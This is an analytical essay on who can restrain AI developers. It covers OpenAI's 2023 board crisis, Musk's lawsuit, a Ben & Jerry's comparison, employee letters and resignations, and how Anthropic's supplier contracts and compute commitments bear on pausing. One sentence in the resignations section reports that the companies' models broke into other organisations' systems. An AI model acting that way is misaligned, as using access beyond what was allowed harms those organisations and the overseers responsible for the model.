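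By Saturday, Microsoft and other investors led by Thrive Capital were privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's staff, which eventually went ahead in February 2024. OpenAI's senior managers also argued with the directors. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the board that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The director probably had the better legal argument, since OpenAI had warned every investor that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

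On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go together. On Monday, 700 of the 770 signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. If they had all gone, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with about 70 employees. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman and now publicly regretted it.

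On 21 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. All the directors except D'Angelo would leave, and two new ones would join him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, which was a partial win for the old directors.

No investor or employee had the legal right to remove the directors who gave way. Nobody knows how many of the 700 signers would have left. Signing was easy, especially once most colleagues had signed, and moving to Microsoft might have cost people the value of their OpenAI shares. The directors could have treated the threat as a bluff, but they would have risked the whole company.

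### Why the board dismissed Altman

Many people saw the dismissal as a failed attempt to make OpenAI safer. Press reports collected by Fried and Reiter describe directors who worried that Altman was turning research into products too hastily. He had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. If safety was the motive, the episode is a serious warning, because a board with complete legal control could not carry out a safety decision.

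The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI after Altman's return, reached a different conclusion in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to dismiss him. OpenAI, which had already reinstated Altman, published only the summary, so outsiders have to rely heavily on its account.

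Safety and trust are hard to separate here. The directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. They could object to that as a lack of candour or as a safety problem, because a board can't hold back a model it doesn't know about. Even directors with no complaint about any particular product might have thought they couldn't keep OpenAI safe with a chief executive they didn't believe.

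The directors may also have had good reasons for the dismissal but handled it badly. They offered the staff no evidence, and Murati, their first interim chief executive, signed a letter demanding their resignation three days after they appointed her. WilmerHale found that they had rushed, without a full inquiry or advance notice to key stakeholders. Better preparation might have won over Murati and kept Sutskever on their side, but it could not have stopped Microsoft from hiring anyone who wanted to leave.

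Toner and McCauley testified in 2026 about the board's decision to dismiss Altman, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their testimony did not settle why the board dismissed him, because the jury never had to decide that question. A loss of trust, made worse by poor execution, seems the most likely explanation. It matches the reason the directors gave on the first day, even though a specific safety concern would probably have been easier to defend to a worried staff.

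Fried and Reiter also blame the board for the later departures of Sutskever and Murati, who both founded rival companies. These departures are harder to attribute to Altman's dismissal, because both had signed the letter that helped to bring him back and both stayed into 2024.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June and filed a similar one in federal court that August. AI Law Wiki reports that he gave up his fraud claims days before the trial, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. A charitable trust requires whoever receives property for a charitable purpose to use it for that purpose. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

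To win on the first claim, Musk had to show that his early exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created such a trust, and that they broke it when they restructured OpenAI. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board, and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to Musk himself. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the damages sought as $150 billion, while *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (The Decoder, 2026) gives $134 billion.

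Much of the evidence concerned who had originally wanted to control OpenAI. In early 2018 Musk proposed to take it over, either with a majority stake in a new for-profit company or by merging it into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused. He left the board that February, citing a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work. Altman testified that Musk's attempts to gain more control had concerned him, and that the founders did not think AGI should be "under the control of any one person". Musk told the jury that the case was simple and that "it's not OK to steal a charity." OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and sued because he couldn't have the company to himself.

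Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, roughly 3.5 per cent of a company then valued at $852 billion. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun" document, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that the trial depended on whom the jurors believed.

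In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said the OpenAI Foundation was in charge in name only. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports his claim that it had hired its first employees a month before the trial and mostly made grants. He said the Foundation's wealth was no defence, just as a bank robber could not defend himself by pointing to the money left in the vault. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, disputed that Musk's donations had come with specific conditions, let alone permanent ones.

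On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman gives the time limit as three years, so, counting back from the federal filing, Musk's claims had to rest on something he could not reasonably have known about before August 2021. OpenAI had argued that any harm took place before 2021, according to American Bazaar. By then it had set up its for-profit company, accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and begun to sell access to a model whose workings it kept secret. As a co-founder, Musk would almost certainly have known about at least some of this.

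A defence based on timing can succeed whether or not anyone broke a promise. The Decoder reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on the accusations. Musk wrote afterwards that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that the only question was when, but the jurors made no such finding.

*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. A donor may sue too late or, like Musk, have a rival business to promote. That leaves enforcement mainly to the attorneys general. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. That October, he and his Delaware counterpart set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring that govern its future conduct, but they did not decide whether it had already betrayed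 its purpose.

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the deadline for suing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Murray and Andhov expect an appeal court to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that point, he would still have to prove that there was a trust and that OpenAI broke it.

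### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever agreed to an unusual board. Nine of the eleven directors were independent of Unilever and chose one another, and only they could remove one of the nine. They had primary responsibility for the company's "social mission", the integrity of its brand and its charitable giving. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the company's money and operations.

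In July 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, led by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank by not renewing the licence of the company's Israeli partner. They had the authority to make that decision but did not control the company's website, where the chief executive published the announcement with an added promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel. The directors had to send their objection to NBC. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued, settled that December and sued again in 2024.

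The directors clearly failed to get what they wanted, but it is less certain how much they cost Unilever. Fried and Reiter note that the company's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement. However, Unilever also published disappointing results then. New York's state pension fund sold its $111 million of Unilever shares in protest, but these made up less than 0.1 per cent of the company. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

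Later events fit less well with Fried and Reiter's description of the directors as "fully insulated" from investors. When Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025, the new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Fried and Reiter respond that the former directors are contesting these changes, and that for more than four years everyone had acted as if Unilever could not remove them.

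Since their paper appeared in May 2026, a federal judge has mostly sided with the owners. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth on 21 August. He held that the 2000 merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on its board. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue payments they say Unilever missed.

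Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). Co-founder Ben Cohen says the company appointed the directors improperly, while the company says it followed the merger agreement. The foundation had already warned that it might have to stop work because it had lost its funding, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). In September Magnum accused Mittal of abusive conduct (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

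The table compares the two disputes, using Fried and Reiter's account and, for events after May 2026, Stempel's.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's, 2021 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the guardians controlled | The whole company | Social mission, brand and charitable giving |
| Who chose the chief executive | The guardians | The owner |
| How the guardians lost | Staff threatened to leave for Microsoft | The owner transferred the Israeli rights and later changed the board's rules |
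| How long it took | Less than five days | More than four years |
| What remained | A nonprofit still in control, with mostly new directors | A few claims in court |

The guardians at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI depended on other people to carry out their decisions, and those people refused. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because they never had the power to run the business, while OpenAI's directors had full power to run theirs but failed because they could not keep the staff.

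OpenAI's investors also can't do what Magnum did, because two attorneys general back the Foundation's power to choose directors. Ben & Jerry's directors had only a contract, which a judge interpreted narrowly.

The comparison is weakest on whether guardians do more harm than good. Fried and Reiter argue that the West Bank decision lay outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainable farming. If so, the case is a warning about guardians who exceed their remit. It is less relevant to guardians of an AI company who block an unsafe model, because doing so is their job.

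### What a handful of disputes can show

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss their chief executive but could not make the dismissal last, so that right does not guarantee control. A few cases can't show how often boards lose, because most disputes probably never become public. Suppose boards and managers clash twenty times, settle eighteen of the disputes in private, and fight the other two in public, where the boards lose both. The boards could still have won anywhere from none to eighteen of the twenty.

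Disputes over control can stay hidden from the public. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades, although the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008, by the directors' account, they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, a closure they thought would devastate the local economy. Fried and Reiter's source for this is the complaint the directors filed fourteen years later. The 2022 settlement was also confidential, and some of its terms became public only because another dispute sent the two sides back to court.

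Trials leave a much fuller public record. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by three o'clock each afternoon. Zico Kolter's testimony came from the same trial, so without Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit the public might still not know that OpenAI's safety committee had ever delayed a model.

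## What employees have been able to change

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back by threatening to leave together. Most other employee campaigns at AI companies have asked for more caution or an end to military work, and have usually won less.

### Letters and petitions

Employees had their clearest success at Google in 2018. Google was then working with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google did not renew the contract, and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. The promise also led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a former DeepMind research scientist.

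The promise lasted until February 2025, when Google removed it. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports their main argument, that Google cannot monitor what anyone does with its models on a network cut off from the outside world. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

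In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) collected explanations from current and former staff for why the same tactic failed the second time. Layoffs had weakened employees' position, and since Maven, Google had shut down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists they had used to organise. Some staff had not even heard of the deal. Google could also point out that its rivals had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, an example that managers did not have to worry about in 2018.

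Objections inside Google can still have some effect. Turner reports that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But reviewers can only object to uses they know about, and under a contract that allows any lawful use, the Pentagon does not have to tell Google what it is doing.

OpenAI's staff won a partial concession on the same issue. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was still pressing Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total later reached nearly 900. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon the same week. After staff protested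 and customers boycotted ChatGPT, Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. It is hard to tell whether the staff or the customers persuaded him.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", the biggest AI letter of the year, asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Management did not resist. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signers, and Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the text. The endorsements are weak evidence that staff can change what their employers do, because the request was addressed to a government and no company had to delay anything to agree.

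### Resignations and the price of speaking

In May 2024 OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team it had set up to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, but Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had then secured. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups, and Leike joined Anthropic. The public learned about the team's problems from Leike when he resigned, but OpenAI lost one of the senior people best placed to argue for safety internally.

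Other people who left had a financial reason to say nothing. Vox reported the same month that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

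OpenAI gave way within a week. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him, and OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the promise of silence. This was a faster and more complete win than any of the petitions against military work achieved. But OpenAI conceded very little, since it gave up a threat it said it had never carried out, and it did so only after a journalist had obtained the documents.

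In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI workers and two from Google DeepMind published a call for a "right to warn", as Robins-Early reported in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. California has since passed a law giving whistleblowers some protection.

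Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake, and that he thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

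Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He objected because he expected a company under pressure to race to end up cutting corners. He had only four months at Anthropic on which to judge its conduct, although he could compare it with OpenAI's.

Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He also called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) records that Altman then made the same promise. Coxon probably hastened these promises, but both companies were already under pressure because their models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Both companies kept building, which was what Coxon had objected to.

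Resignations over military work have achieved less. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over its Pentagon deal in March 2026. Turner left Google DeepMind, and a Google director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reported that in October the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were about to. They were still protesting the work that employees had asked Google to refuse in April.

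### Speaking out or refusing work while staying

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, but did not resign. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His statement is better evidence about the state of the work than the similar claims outside critics had made for years, because he does that work and had little to gain by making his employer look unprepared. He did not say what Anthropic should stop doing, so it is hard to measure what he changed.

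In March 2026, staff from Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the brief made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on Google, because they remembered Maven and feared that the company might back out again. This may have slowed the negotiations, but Google signed its contract in April.

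Refusing to work is the rarest of these methods. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, stopped working the day after the Pentagon contract became public, took sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not work for a company that was going to help kill people. One person's refusal rarely stops a project. If an engineer refuses to use a half-tested model, for example, colleagues can still use it.

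A union could organise many people to refuse at once. Fortune reported that DeepMind staff turned to the Communication Workers Union in May 2026 and that, according to the union, they wanted to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using Google's AI.

### What a delay could cost an employee

Employees paid in shares have a reason to want the company to move quickly. OpenAI's valuation rose more than tenfold between the staff share sale of February 2024 and the Musk trial in May 2026, though new investors' money accounts for part of the increase. Until the company goes public, its staff can sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that staff had few chances to sell at first, but OpenAI later moved towards more frequent sales to appease current and former employees. During the November 2023 crisis, outside investors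 were pulling out of one of these sales and considering whether to value the equity at zero.

Suppose an employee earns $400,000 a year and holds shares worth $4 million. The company is about to release a model that everyone expects to raise the share price by 25 per cent, making those shares worth $5 million. The safety team asks for another six months of testing.

| What happens during the delay | Chance | Value of the shares afterwards | Cost to the employee |
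|---|---|---|---|
| No rival catches up | 50% | $5 million, six months late | $40,000 |
| A rival releases a similar model first | 30% | $4.5 million | $500,000 |
| A rival takes many of the company's customers | 20% | $3.6 million | $1.4 million |

The $40,000 is six months' interest on the $1 million gain, at 8 per cent a year. The employee's expected loss across the three outcomes is $450,000, which is more than a year's salary, while a colleague with no shares would lose nothing.

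Releasing the model on time could also cost the employee money. Suppose an accident would halve the value of the shares, from $5 million to $2.5 million. The employee would then gain financially from the delay only if it removed more than an 18 per cent chance of an accident, because 18 per cent of the $2.5 million loss is $450,000, which is what the delay would cost the employee. A 10 per cent chance of a serious accident would alarm most people outside the company, but removing it would not make up for the money this employee would lose from the delay.

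Before a company lists on the stock market, its staff have a strong reason to avoid anything that might lower the share price or delay the day they can sell. After the listing, they can sell shares and buy other investments, and an employee who has sold half the shares in this example would lose only half as much from a delay. If that is right, caution should be least popular among staff in the months before a listing, which is OpenAI's position now.

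### Whether researchers restrain the company or push it on

Some people think the strongest check inside an AI company is the researchers it would struggle to replace. Turner based his campaign at Google on this theory. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that it depended on a few stars. He thought Dean alone might be enough. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and about 250 colleagues petitioned him to use his influence. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, passed it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never heard what they thought of it.

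The plan failed, but it may not have tested the theory behind it. Turner believes Dean never threatened to leave over the Pentagon contract, and a company has little reason to fear a resignation nobody has threatened. Dean left by August 2026, although Pichai tried to keep him. Google had signed the contract before he left, and no public evidence connects his departure to it.

The opposite view is that wealth leads researchers to support growth. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI's employees had unusually few interests that might outweigh the value of their shares. Ordinary workers may fear that the pursuit of profit will lower their wages or eliminate their jobs, but AI developers could easily find other work. By 2026 this was less true at Google, where a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was reducing headcounts and making protest harder. Fear of losing their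 jobs may deter staff from opposing a launch at least as much as the value of their shares does.

Wealth can also make people more independent, because researchers who have already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign. Mills points out that earlier researchers who quit over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their stock. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so attacking both companies could have cost him money.

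Both views are partly right, because they concern different demands. Employees have the most power when nearly all of them want the same thing, and owning shares makes that more likely when the company's value is threatened than when someone proposes a delay. A few irreplaceable employees could force a delay on their own, but only if they were willing to leave. The protests over military work are weak evidence of how shares affect employees' demands, because most of the known signers worked at Google, whose share price depends far less on any one AI contract than OpenAI's does on its next model.

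### Who speaks in public

People who sign letters may not be typical of their colleagues. A copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" signatures made on the day the letter was published (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Of these, 533 (47 per cent) came from staff at Anthropic and 191 from staff at Google, a much larger company. Anthropic has long recruited people who worry about AI, so the letter probably overstates how common that worry is across the industry.

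Fear of the consequences of speaking out biases the record the other way. Almost a quarter of those signers, 267 people, withheld their names even though their chief executives supported the letter. Before May 2024, former OpenAI employees who had signed the exit agreement could not criticise the company at all, so the small number of public critics from those years is weak evidence of how many critics there were in total.

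Staff who favour speed are the hardest to count, because they have little reason to write an open letter while the company is doing what they want.

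## What contracts and accounts show about investors, suppliers and customers

Large investors and suppliers can put pressure on an AI company through their contracts with it, so they rarely need an open letter. Anthropic had to describe many of its contracts when it listed its shares in November 2026. These contracts give a few technology companies ways to influence Anthropic without votes.

### Shareholders that are also suppliers

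After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4 per cent, according to Zinner, who took the figures from the final prospectus. Neither has general voting rights. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of the same non-voting stock alongside the listing, at the public price of $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

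Google has at least five roles in Anthropic's business. It owns part of the company, rents it computers, offers it financing, sells its Claude models to cloud customers and competes with it through Gemini. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) shows that Amazon and Microsoft are in a similar position. Rijo also reports that Anthropic pays cloud companies fees on nearly half of its sales.

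Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Gains like these give Amazon a reason to favour whatever raises Anthropic's value. Amazon also earns money by renting computers to Anthropic, which might have rented fewer if it had been more cautious.

Suppliers get more leverage from their contracts than from their shares. The table draws on Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) and Rijo's two articles about the October filing, the second of which is *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

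| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | The supplier's leverage | Builds rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion by July 2033 | Can defer financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Provides up to $15 billion in stages, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Is owed the minimum even if Anthropic uses less | Yes |
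| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Charges 13% interest instead of 9% on rent it finances during a "Breach Period" | No |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Yes |

Google's revenue targets matter most for safety decisions. In March 2026 Google offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing, on conditions that included targets for revenue over the preceding twelve months. If Anthropic held back a profitable model and missed a target, Google could defer the money without mentioning the model. Anthropic says it has beaten these targets in the past, but it blacked out the figures in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how long it could delay a model and still meet them.

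The listing reduced this leverage. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which counted towards the $20 billion, and AMD bought $2.5 billion, which counted towards a similar commitment. Anthropic therefore received about $12.5 billion at once that it would otherwise have received only after meeting conditions.

Ownership limits offer little protection. Amazon's agreement capped its stake at 12 per cent, but Amazon could waive the cap. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent, so it seems to have waived the cap, unless the agreement counts shares differently.

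SpaceX supplies computing power to Anthropic, a competitor, and could take it away. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. But SpaceX may need the contract at least as much as Anthropic does. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that one unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic.

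Zinner cautions that a supplier may have such rights without having used them to press Anthropic. Such pressure would also be hard to detect, because a manager who knows Google's target might drop the idea of a delay before anyone at Google heard about it. The clearest public case of a supplier using its leverage is Microsoft's offer in November 2023 to hire OpenAI's staff, which Microsoft needed no contractual right to make.

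### What fixed bills do to a pause

Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage", and it can end each of those three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

About $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, almost $3 billion less than the amount due, which does not include staff pay.

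Anthropic expects growth to close the gap. It says in its filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter, so this expectation is reasonable if nothing interrupts sales.

If a safety problem made Anthropic withdraw all its models from sale for three months, it would lose about $17 billion in revenue and still owe nearly $18 billion, assuming its bills fell evenly over the year. It could afford this. Mowshowitz calculated in October that it had $131 billion on hand, and the listing brought in about $117 billion more after fees. Together these would cover the whole year's commitments more than three times.

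Anthropic could survive a quarter without sales, but it probably could not stop growing for several years and still pay its suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments to them is conditional or can be cancelled, for instance because a supplier has yet to find financing. The other $680 billion or so equals ten years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

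Fixed bills also remove one ordinary reason to pause, which is to save money. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter. If half of that went on research and training, and Anthropic paid only for what it used, stopping that work for a quarter would save about $5 billion. If it had to pay anyway, stopping would save almost nothing, and the computers would sit idle unless staff found other work for them. Because that work could be safety testing, the contracts don't oblige Anthropic to train larger models, but they do make another training run look cheap.

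Anthropic has some room to slow down. It bought $5 billion of its third-quarter computing on short-term contracts, which cost more but are easier to leave. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice. Even a company with enormous bills can stop briefly. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agreeing in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

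It is hard to say how much the bills matter compared with competition. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its research. A company that believes this would be reluctant to pause even if it had no bills to pay.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

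Microsoft's early contracts with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which gave it a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, according to Fortune (2025). The clause was meant to serve the public by keeping the most powerful systems out of an investor's hands, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

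OpenAI publicly defined AGI as a system that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The programmer Simon Willison, in his history of the AGI clause in OpenAI's private agreement with Microsoft, quotes a report that the agreement used a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

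The two definitions could easily give different answers. A system that outperformed most scientists might earn little if competitors sold something similar cheaply, while a much less capable system might earn $100 billion from advertising. Neither definition measured how dangerous a system was, although the answer would determine who controlled the technology.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms of their partnership in October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, and again in April 2026. Lockwood summarises the October terms that cover research methods, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes the April changes.

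| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Payments no longer depend on the answer |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Excludes AGI | Lasts until 2032 and includes AGI | Lasts until 2032 but is not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Could end or change at AGI | Last until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | Not separately described |
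| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | 20% | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | 20% until 2030, up to an undisclosed cap |

Under the October terms, OpenAI and Microsoft would both have had a strong financial interest in the panel's decision on whether a system was AGI, even though the payments could be spread over a longer period. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, for example, it would have paid Microsoft $10 billion a year, so a two-year dispute over whether a system was AGI would have affected $20 billion in payments.

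According to OpenAI's announcement, the October terms also limited the computing power Microsoft could use to try to build AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI. The limits were well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. The two companies had thus privately agreed how large one of the world's AGI projects could be.

In April 2026 the companies made the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". This seems to have ended the AGI clause's effect on those payments and removed most of the commercial reason to argue over the definition of AGI. OpenAI also became free to sell its models through other cloud companies.

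Microsoft and OpenAI still depend heavily on each other. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded that amount as revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. At the end of the year, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion in payments of this kind, about three months' worth at the average rate. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis that puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70 per cent. Relying this much on one customer leaves Microsoft in a weak position to threaten OpenAI.

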